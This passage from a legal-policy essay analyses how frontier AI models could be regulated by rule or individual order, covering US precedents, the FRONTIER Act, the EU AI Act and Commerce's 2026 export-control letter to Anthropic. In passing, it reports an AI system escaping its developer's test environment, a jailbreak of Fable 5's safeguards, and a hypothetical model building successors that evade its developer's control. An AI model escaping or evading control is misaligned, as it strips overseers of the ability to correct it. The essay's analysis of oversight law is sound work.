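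They propose that Congress exempt model licensing from the APA's procedures, White House review and the Paperwork Reduction Act. This would mainly speed up rulemaking, since the licensing criteria would still be rules that apply to every developer. The decision on each license would be an order with or without the exemption. Existing law also lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause". Mark and Scher cite *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), in which a federal appeals court upheld security rules on pilots' certificates that the government had issued without notice. Courts read the exception narrowly, but it sometimes allows an agency facing a real emergency to issue a rule quickly instead of an order.

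Some of these exemptions might save less time than Mark and Scher hope. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) calculates that White House review took only 3 to 9 percent of the total time for economically significant rules in five sample years, averaging 5.8 percent. For a rule that takes 2.4 years, the average works out to about seven weeks. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. Most of the delay seems to come from the agency's own work, and some of that work, such as choosing and defending a test, would be necessary for an order too.

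### Favoritism, first cases and untouched rivals

An official who can act against one company at a time can choose a company the government dislikes. Quartz reported in June that the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The same month, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models through an export-control letter addressed to the company. Whether or not either measure was justified, a developer that has quarreled with an administration has good reason to fear giving officials the power to act against a single company.

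In his June essay, Amodei asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and Anthropic's options of limited grounds and court enforcement would provide some. The Kill Switch bill provides less, because it requires consultation only with other officials of the same administration and defines loss of control loosely enough to fit many companies' systems at one time or another. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would be suspicious of Anthropic as well, accusing it of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

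The Constitution might require clearer standards anyway. The Supreme Court has not decided whether AI models or their outputs count as protected speech. If they do, Mark and Scher expect that a licensing system would need clear criteria, prompt decisions and court review, and that the government would have to justify each refusal, unless a court found the system content-neutral.

Officials can enforce a rule selectively too, but a company can then at least show that a rival has crossed the published threshold.

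The first company to receive an order also faces burdens that later ones avoid. Company A would have to argue about the 40 tasks, the time limits and the line of 20 when all of them were new, and its product might be off the market while it did so. Amodei called a six-week delay that Anthropic imposed on its own next training run "very substantial", given how close its competitors are. An order could easily last that long, since a company under the Kill Switch bill might wait months for a court to rule. The company with the most capable model will often be first because it crosses the line first, which seems fair enough. It seems less fair if Company A comes first because it tested its model thoroughly and told the agency what it found, while Company B did neither, and developers would soon notice that candor put them at a disadvantage.

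An agency could soften this by giving the first company extra time to comply when the danger allows it, or by testing all the leading models before it issues any order. Neither would help much in the emergencies for which orders are most useful.

An order to Company A does nothing about Company B, and this is the hardest objection to answer. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, Company B will probably have an equally dangerous model before Company A has finished its appeal. The public would then be hardly any safer, and Company B might have picked up Company A's customers. The order still makes sense when the danger comes from something particular to Company A, such as weak safeguards or an incident already under way, but much less so when it comes from a capability that every leading model will soon have.

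Anthropic's framework requires the agency to hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". But the agency can't tell which models are equivalent until it has chosen a common test and a threshold. If it has to apply that threshold to every developer, it has already done most of what writing a rule requires.

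## The case for setting the threshold by rule and applying it by order

Most of what an agency has to decide about the 40 tasks is the same for every developer. Only the score, and sometimes the circumstances behind it, is specific to one developer. An agency could therefore settle the common questions once, in a rule, and issue a short order whenever it finds that a particular model has crossed the threshold set by the rule.

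Under the invented statute, the rule would list the tasks, fix the time, tools and number of runs, and set the threshold at 20. It would also specify that the agency's own test counts, which the plain rule left open. The order would state that the agency tested Company A's model under those conditions, that the model completed 23 tasks, and that the Act's duties now apply. Company A could still dispute the 23. It could try to show that the agency gave the model more time than the rule allows, or that something unusual about the model makes the rule a bad fit. But it could no longer argue in its own case that the threshold should be 25, because that argument belonged in the comment period.

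Agencies in other fields have set standards by rule and applied them by order for decades. The leading Supreme Court cases all involved statutes that entitled the affected party to a hearing, and the Court still let agencies narrow the hearing by rule. An agency whose statute requires no hearing should be able to use this approach more easily.

### Storer, Texaco and Campbell

The FCC dismissed Storer Broadcasting's application on the day it adopted its ownership limit, because Storer already had five television stations. Storer never got a "full hearing," which would have included evidence and cross-examination. In *United States v. Storer Broadcasting Co.* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court read the Communications Act and the FCC's procedures together as requiring a full hearing only for applicants who gave adequate reasons for waiving or amending the rule. It also held that Storer could challenge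 the rule itself in court immediately because the rule already harmed the company.

Eight years later the U.S. Supreme Court extended this to natural gas in *Federal Power Commission v. Texaco Inc.* (1964). Many gas producers had contracts that raised their prices automatically, for instance when the market price went up, and the Federal Power Commission thought that one increase was setting off others across whole regions. After taking written comments, it made a rule rejecting any application that relied on such a contract. It then turned down Texaco and Pan American without the hearing that the Natural Gas Act provided. The justices threw out Texaco's challenge because the company had sued in the wrong court, and decided against Pan American on the merits. They held that the Commission could bar applicants "at the threshold" if they neither met the rule nor gave reasons for a waiver, and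 Pan American had never asked for a waiver.

Company A disputes its score, whereas nobody disputed how many stations Storer owned or what Pan American's contracts contained. A case about disability benefits is therefore a closer analogy.

Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old former hotel maid, applied for disability benefits in 1979 because of a bad back and high blood pressure. The Social Security agency had to decide what work she could still do and whether enough such jobs existed. Until 1978, vocational experts had testified about the jobs in each case, and critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants differently. The government replaced the testimony with a published grid, which officials used to look up the result for a claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience. An agency judge found that Campbell could do "light work", which under the grid meant she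 was not disabled.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Campbell's abilities were a fact about one person, and she was entitled to present evidence on them at a hearing. The number and types of jobs in the national economy was an issue "not unique to each claimant", which a rule could settle as fairly as a hearing could. The government did not have to give her a new chance to rebut the job figures, because it had already tested them in a rulemaking. Claimants could still offer evidence that the grid did not apply to them.

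By analogy, a rule could settle whether completing 20 of 40 tasks amounts to an ability to automate AI research, since that is a general question like the job figures. An order could then determine Company A's score, which is specific to one company in the way that Campbell's back condition was specific to her. No court has yet applied these cases to an AI model.

Campbell's case also shows that once a rule has settled everything else, the outcome can depend on a single finding. One doctor had written that she could return to "light-duty work", while another thought she could lift only 10 pounds, and light work sometimes meant lifting 20. The agency's judge rejected the second report and never asked her how much she could lift. On a later application, the government found her disabled from 1981. Justices Brennan and Marshall both accepted the grid but criticized the hearing, and Marshall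 would have sent the case back. For Company A, the decisive finding is whether the count is 18 tasks or 23. An agency that saves time on the general questions should probably spend some of it on the finding that decides the case.

A company must also have a real chance to argue that the rule should not apply to it. In *Sun Oil Company v. Federal Power Commission*, a federal appeals court read *Storer* and *Texaco* as preserving a hearing for an applicant who alleges facts that could justify a waiver. Company A might meet that standard if it alleged that its model passed only with the help of a research tool that the company had since withdrawn. A complaint that 20 is too low would probably fail, because it is an objection to the rule as a whole.

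In all three Supreme Court cases, Congress had also given the agency ample power to make rules for the program. An AI agency would need similar power to make rules on tests and thresholds, and the main pending bill doesn't clearly grant it.

### Coverage by rule in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, combines general thresholds with orders to individual developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would make the rules, and the Secretary of Commerce would issue the orders.

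The duties come in three tiers. Every company that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports on its models and report serious incidents. Large developers, as defined by the revenue and spending figures given earlier, would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Companies in the top tier, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether they were controlling catastrophic risks adequately.

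Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary could raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. An increase would require notice and comment, could take effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication, and would apply only to duties arising after that. The Under Secretary would have to consider at least every two years whether an increase was warranted, and publish the conclusion and reasons.

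Because the Under Secretary can't lower the thresholds, coverage is very predictable, and no small company would have to fear that an official might extend the law to it. But the same subsection requires the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that capture the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Better algorithms will often be a reason to lower a computing threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations became as dangerous as today's largest ones, the Under Secretary couldn't lower the threshold to cover it unless Congress amended the Act.

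### The emergency order and its clock

Section 8 would let the Secretary suspend or restrict one developer's work on a model, including its use inside the company, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is roughly a present or impending risk that, in a single incident, the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons help that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. The finding is broader than a capability determination because it would also have to cover who can use the model and how well the developer's safeguards work.

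The Secretary could begin with a provisional order. Before it was issued, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary explained in writing that the danger was too imminent to wait. The table shows the slowest permitted timeline for an order served on Company A on 1 March.

| Step | Limit in the bill | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary serves the provisional order | Takes effect on service | 1 March |
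| Company A applies for a hearing | 10 days after service | 11 March |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after receiving the application | 10 April |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days after service, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is earlier | 15 April |
| Final order lapses, unless renewed | 90 days after issue | 14 July |

The Secretary could issue a final order only while the provisional order was in force, and only after deciding on the hearing application or after the 10 days had passed without an application. On the slowest timetable, five days would remain between the decision and the lapse of the provisional order. If a company applied on 3 March, the decision could come by 2 April and the provisional order could lapse by 9 April. The Secretary would gain nothing by stalling, because the provisional order would still lapse and a second one on the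 same matter would need materially different facts.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer. Each renewal of the final order could last up to 90 days and would require a new finding on the facts at that time. Company A could also apply to have the order removed and would get an answer within 14 days.

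No court could review a provisional order until there was a final one, except on a claim that the law itself or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. Read literally, the bill would also prevent review of a provisional order that lapsed without a final order. A Secretary with a weak case could therefore stop work on a model for 45 days and then drop the matter without defending the order in court.

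A final order could be challenged directly in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within 10 days and apply arbitrary-and-capricious review. The order would stay in force during the review unless the court suspended it. Disobeying it could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Restrictions imposed on that ground outside the section would be unenforceable. This partly addresses the concern about political favoritism, although an official could still give a different reason and try to use another law.

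### Who would choose the tests

If the Secretary has published methods that bear on an imminent-risk finding, section 8(b) requires the Secretary to apply them to the developer's case before making the finding, and to attach the resulting technical assessment. The 40 tasks, with their time limits and tools, might be one such method. But a provisional order needs no technical assessment, and the bill does not require the Secretary to publish methods. A Secretary who never published a test would have more discretion than one who did, which seems the wrong incentive.

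The bill also leaves open whether the methods would need notice and comment. Section 3(a) requires that procedure for "each regulation prescribed under this Act", but it probably doesn't cover the methods. The bill describes them as "published" by the Secretary, while section 3 gives rulemaking powers to the Under Secretary, for a list of subjects that does not include the methods. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* calls those powers "narrow".

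The APA might still require comments. It exempts interpretive rules, general statements of policy and rules about an agency's own procedure, but not rules that bind people with the force of law. A document that only set out how to run the 40 tasks would have a fair chance of being exempt, since the Secretary would still have to decide what a score of 23 implied about risk. If the document also stated that any model completing 20 tasks presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary treated this as conclusive, a court would be much more likely to require notice and comment. It might also ask what gave the Secretary the power to make such a rule. These are all inferences from the bill's wording and general doctrine.

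Publishing methods without comment would save months at the start, but the Secretary would have a harder time defending them later. In *Campbell*, the government could refuse to reopen the job figures because they had already been tested in rulemaking. Methods that officials had only posted on a website would lack that protection. Company A could presumably use its hearing to argue that the tools were unrealistic or the runs too few, and Company B could make the same arguments in its own case.

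For the very largest developers, a licensed verifier would choose the tests before the Secretary became involved. To get a license, an organization would have to submit a plan naming its benchmarks, metrics and methodologies, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. A decision on a license is an order, so the government would approve tests one verifier at a time. Two developers with similar models but different verifiers could face quite different tests. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

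### Reception and status of the bill

Obernolte and Trahan circulated an earlier draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The July version includes the emergency power. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* says it is still "a visibility bill at heart" (mostly about disclosure), but with "a big stick attached".

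The Alliance for a Better Future, which supports the FRONTIER Act, praised its "meaningful emergency response authority" in a statement that Capitol Releases carried. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out in U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

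The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. This makes the one-way thresholds matter more. If a dangerous model fell below 10²⁶ operations, the federal duties wouldn't apply to its developer, and states couldn't pass new reporting or audit laws to cover it.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July, and it has not become law. The House referred it that day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action. In mid-September, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer pressed House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

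### Classification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already combines individual decisions with a general threshold. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard changes as the technology advances, but the 10²⁵ figure stays the same until someone amends it.

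The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which amends or supplements details of a law under a power granted by that law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to block the change and can extend that period by another three. The Commission normally publishes a draft for comment first, but unlike American agencies making rules, it has no general duty to respond to important comments.

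Article 52 sets the procedure for individual models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may submit, with the notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects these arguments, the classification stands. Nothing in the Act suspends the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

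The Commission can also designate a model individually if the provider has failed to notify it. For models below 10²⁵ operations, it can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria for these smaller models are in Annex XIII and include size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

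No individual designation of an AI model appears to be public as of early December 2026. This is not very surprising, because the developers of the largest models have to notify the Commission anyway. The Commission needs the power to designate individual models mainly for companies that fail to notify it and for models that are highly capable despite using less computing power.

### What a company can challenge in Europe

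EU law gives a company much stronger rights against an individual decision than against a general act. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before the EU's institutions take an individual measure that would adversely affect them. The Commission would therefore have to hear Company A before designating its model or rejecting its arguments, but not before lowering the threshold for everyone.

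Similarly, Company A could challenge a decision in court more easily than a delegated act. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it could challenge a decision addressed to it within two months. It could challenge a delegated act only if the act concerned it directly and needed no implementing measures, or if the act concerned it both directly and individually, which companies rarely manage to show. These tests are settled law, but it is unclear how they would apply here. Lowering the threshold would automatically trigger the duty to notify, which supports Company A's case that no implementing measures are needed. The Commission might reply that its later ruling on the company's arguments is an implementing measure, and that Company A should wait for it.

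Under Article 277, a company that waits to contest a general act can still argue that it is unlawful when challenging a decision based on that act.

### How hard a numerical presumption is to rebut

The words "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and "exceptionally" also appear in the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law that imposes duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that run very large online platforms. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it exceeds certain numerical thresholds, and one company has gone to court over what it takes to overturn that presumption.

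In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), TikTok's owner did not deny before the General Court that it had passed all the relevant thresholds: a market value of €75 billion and, for three years running, 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022. ByteDance argued that the numbers were misleading, and in particular that its position did not yet meet the law's requirement of being "entrenched and durable".

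ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, received the company's reply a week later and designated it on 5 September. It rejected the rebuttal without opening a full market investigation, as the Act permits when the arguments do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question. ByteDance complained to the court that the Commission had dismissed evidence because it wasn't numerical and had wrongly demanded "convincing" proof. The Commission conceded that non-numerical arguments could count if they related directly to the thresholds. The judges added that the distinction between numerical and non-numerical arguments may be artificial, since figures often support a qualitative point.

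ByteDance still lost. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hearing* notice for the appeal, the General Court found that the Commission was fully entitled to treat the company as a gatekeeper. The court had refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. Even with a fast-track procedure, the judgment came ten months after the designation, by which time an AI model might well be obsolete.

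The appeal has centered on how much proof a rebuttal needs. ByteDance told the judges that it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not disprove it outright (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). Its lawyer argued that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok's users also use other platforms and so are not locked in. The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups could still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*).

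In October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing the appeal. The opinion would require a "high degree of plausibility". Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, places this standard between the mere doubts that ByteDance thought sufficient and the near-certainty that the Act's wording seemed to require. The opinion covers only part of the case and does not bind the Court, which has yet to rule.

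The case is probably a good but imperfect guide to the AI Act. Article 52 does not contain the word "manifestly", so a court could require somewhat less of AI developers. TikTok also had nearly three times the required number of users, and a company just over a threshold would have a better argument. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) reports that Meta partly succeeded against the Commission in another case under the same Act as TikTok's. Still, a provider that attempts a rebuttal should expect to carry most of the burden, and to comply in the meantime.

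### Company A under both laws

Suppose Company A trained its model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Both laws would then cover the model, whether it scored 23 or 18.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Company A would have to file its reports because it had passed 10²⁶ operations. The model's score would matter mainly if the Secretary considered an emergency order, and even then 23 tasks would not be enough, because automating AI research is not one of the bill's catastrophic risks. The Secretary would have to connect it to one, perhaps by showing that the model was building successors that could evade the company's control, and then show that the danger was present or impending. Company A could argue at the hearing that the right score was 18. It could also accept the 23 and still win, because a high score on research tasks is weak evidence that more than 50 people are in danger.

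In the EU, Company A would be 30 times over the threshold and would have two weeks to notify the Commission. Its score of 18 out of 40 tasks would hardly help it, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and if those complete about 20, a model that completes 18 is close to the frontier. Company B, with a similar model, would come under the same duties without anyone having to run the 40 tasks on it.

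The outcomes differ much more if Company B got the same abilities from only 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission could still designate Company B's model individually and cite its benchmark results. Under the FRONTIER Act, Company B would not be a frontier developer, so the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it. The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to include it. But other federal powers might be easier to use against Company B than against Company A, because the clause that makes section 8 the only route protects only frontier developers.

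### The dispute moves to the test

A skeptic could object that putting the test into a rule only moves the argument to the rulemaking. Every developer will fight over the test conditions, and each will know roughly which limits on time and tools would keep its own models under 20.

Still, moving the argument to the rulemaking has advantages. It would take place once, before the agency had taken anyone's product off the market, and Company B would have good reason to point out a condition that suited only Company A. A developer that thought the final test irrational could challenge it in court without waiting for an order, as *Storer* allowed.

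A rule can also narrow the remaining dispute by requiring the average of several runs. Under the earlier assumptions, a single run's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.2 tasks, so one score of 23 is weak evidence that a model belongs above 20. With ten runs, the standard deviation of the average would fall to about 1 task (3.2 divided by the square root of 10), and an average of 23 would be strong evidence. If Company A's own ten runs then averaged 18, the two sides would know that they had tested differently and could look for the reason.

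The objection is stronger if the agency has to keep the tasks secret and replace them. Each new set is in effect a new test, and a company whose model scores 23 on it will argue that the new tasks are easier than the ones for which the agency set the threshold at 20. The agency could respond by running older models on both sets and adjusting the threshold, but the company would have to take much of that on trust.

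Lawmakers have also tended to settle the easier question by general rule. The AI Act and the FRONTIER Act both set a figure for computing power that applies to everyone, but leave what a model can do largely to individual decisions, private verifiers or methods that officials may or may not publish. The Social Security grid did the opposite, settling the contested general facts by rule and leaving officials to find out how much one person could lift. The Commission could move toward that approach by adding benchmarks through a delegated act. The Commerce Department would first need Congress to give it the power to set test methods by regulation.

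## A published rule and a letter to one company in US export control, 2025 and 2026

The Commerce Department has regulated frontier models by both rule and order. The Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 before such models existed, lets the department require a license to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department used the Act in January 2025 to publish a general rule covering the weights of large AI models, and in June 2026 to send Anthropic a letter about two of its models.

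### The AI Diffusion Rule

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, and it limited how many some countries could buy. It also added entry 4E091 to the control list, which covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a license to send those weights to much of the world. The entry excluded models whose weights anyone can download.

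This was an interim final rule, which an agency issues first and takes comments on afterward. BIS gave the public until 15 May 2025 to comment and companies until the same date to comply with most of it. A developer could work out from its own training records whether the new entry covered its model, and BIS made no finding about what any particular model could do.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the department announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule, so nobody ever had to comply. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department's reason, that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements.

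Lawyers still disagree about what the press release did. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes entry 4E091 as currently unenforced. The second description is probably more accurate, since a press release doesn't remove a rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. Most agencies would need a new round of notice and comment to repeal such a rule, because the APA counts repeal as rulemaking, but Congress has exempted export controls from that requirement.

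### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organizations that defend important software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their finding reached the administration, reportedly through Amazon's chief executive.

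At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a license to export either model, and "exporting" included giving access to a foreign national inside the United States, even one of Anthropic's own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, puts the time allowed to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

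Press accounts seem to conflict on whether the letter gave a reason for the restrictions. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says Lutnick gave no basis for them. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, says he cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both accounts could be right, because Lutnick seems to have named the type of risk that the regulation requires without giving facts to support it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific details and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards.

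Anthropic therefore received only one of the four parts of a capability determination, the legal consequence. It is as if the agency had told Company A that the Act's duties applied to its model without mentioning the 40 tasks, the threshold of 20 or the score.

Talks began immediately, and Reuters reported that Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. It also reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. On 18 June members of the House wrote to the department. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) describes the action as a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole AI industry.

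Lutnick eased the restrictions in a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. This time Lutnick gave some reasons. The department had evaluated "diversion risks", and he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he kept the remaining requirements in force "until further notice", so Fable 5 remained unavailable.

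A third letter, on 30 June, lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Lutnick relied on three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for this and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

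### Two accounts of the jailbreak

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

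Anthropic said the technique was narrow and revealed a few simple flaws that other public models could also find. By the end of the month it had acknowledged that, in one case, Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But it reported that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

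Anthropic had an interest in this dispute, and it did not answer Sacks's charge that it refused to fix the problem in either of its statements. But much of the disagreement was about facts that a laboratory could check. A government team with Amazon's report could probably have found out within days whether Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit code. If Anthropic was right that it can, the jailbreak was weak evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already on sale.

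Supporters of orders could still point to the new classifier that Anthropic trained, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A rulemaking would hardly have produced the classifier in 18 days. But the restrictions also took a product away from customers worldwide, including defenders who had been using it to find and repair software flaws.

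### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS has used "is informed" letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Under the regulation that Lutnick cited, 15 CFR 744.22(b), BIS may inform a company that a specified export needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The requirement binds the company at once. The company can apply for a license, but it risks prosecution if it exports without one.

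The same regulation lets BIS give notice in the Federal Register instead of by letter, so it could have addressed every developer of similar models. Letters are faster and stay private unless someone leaks them. They also often come before a public rule, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could write such a rule here by identifying the technical parameters that concern it and publishing them in a temporary category of the control list, so that all developers would know what was controlled.

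Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a license is required, on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The Act requires a notice-and-comment period in the process for identifying such technologies, so a challenger could ask whether the department ever put frontier models through that process.

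It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. The House passed a bill in January to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in listed countries to restrict nationals of every foreign country.

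Rozenshtein considers the department's legal theory plausible on its face, because the regulations define technology broadly enough that some of a model's answers could qualify. The Harvard essay predicts the department will argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it vast numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. The essay says this argument would probably fail, because the regulations don't treat potential access to a technology as releasing it.

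### The exemption from the APA

For export controls, Congress removed most of the grounds a company would have in an ordinary program for arguing that a letter like this was arbitrary or that the department skipped a required procedure. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, functions carried out under the Act are not subject to sections 551, 553 through 559, or 701 through 706 of title 5, which contain the APA's definitions of rule and order, its procedures for making both, and its provisions on court review. The exemption covered both the June letter and the Diffusion Rule, so the APA did not require BIS to take comments on the rule, though BIS did.

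Civil penalties are an important exception, because the department must offer a hearing on the record, as in formal adjudication, before it can impose one under the Act. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the letter and raised its objections at that hearing, but it would also have risked criminal prosecution, which few companies would do.

A company that complies can still bring three kinds of challenge: an appeal within the department, a constitutional claim in court, or a claim in court that the official exceeded the statute.

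Under the export regulations, anyone directly harmed by a BIS action may appeal within 45 days to the Under Secretary in charge of the bureau. The Under Secretary can choose whether to hold an informal hearing, and the action normally stays in force during the appeal. Lutnick issued the June letter himself, so Anthropic would have been asking the Under Secretary to overrule a superior.

Courts can usually hear constitutional claims even when a statute broadly bars court review, unless Congress clearly meant to exclude those claims. The Supreme Court held this in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which Lawfare cites in discussing a different national-security statute. A company claiming that an export control denied it due process would first have to show that the government had taken something the Constitution protects. Courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries.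 Anthropic might have had a better argument about its users and employees inside the United States.

A claim that the official exceeded the statute has to meet a demanding test. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the company could not use the APA to challenge the department's reading of export law. The company could win only by showing that the department had plainly exceeded the limits Congress set, and it lost. That is harder to show when the law is unsettled, so a novel legal theory, such as treating remote access as an export, is hard to challenge.

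Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the court to vacate the directive and signaled that it would seek an injunction. The company argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

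### Executive Order 14409 and the secret threshold

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for the voluntary reviews that De Mooy criticized. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the classified tests and the framework for the reviews. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers could ask whether a model was covered and help choose the "trusted partners" who would receive it first.

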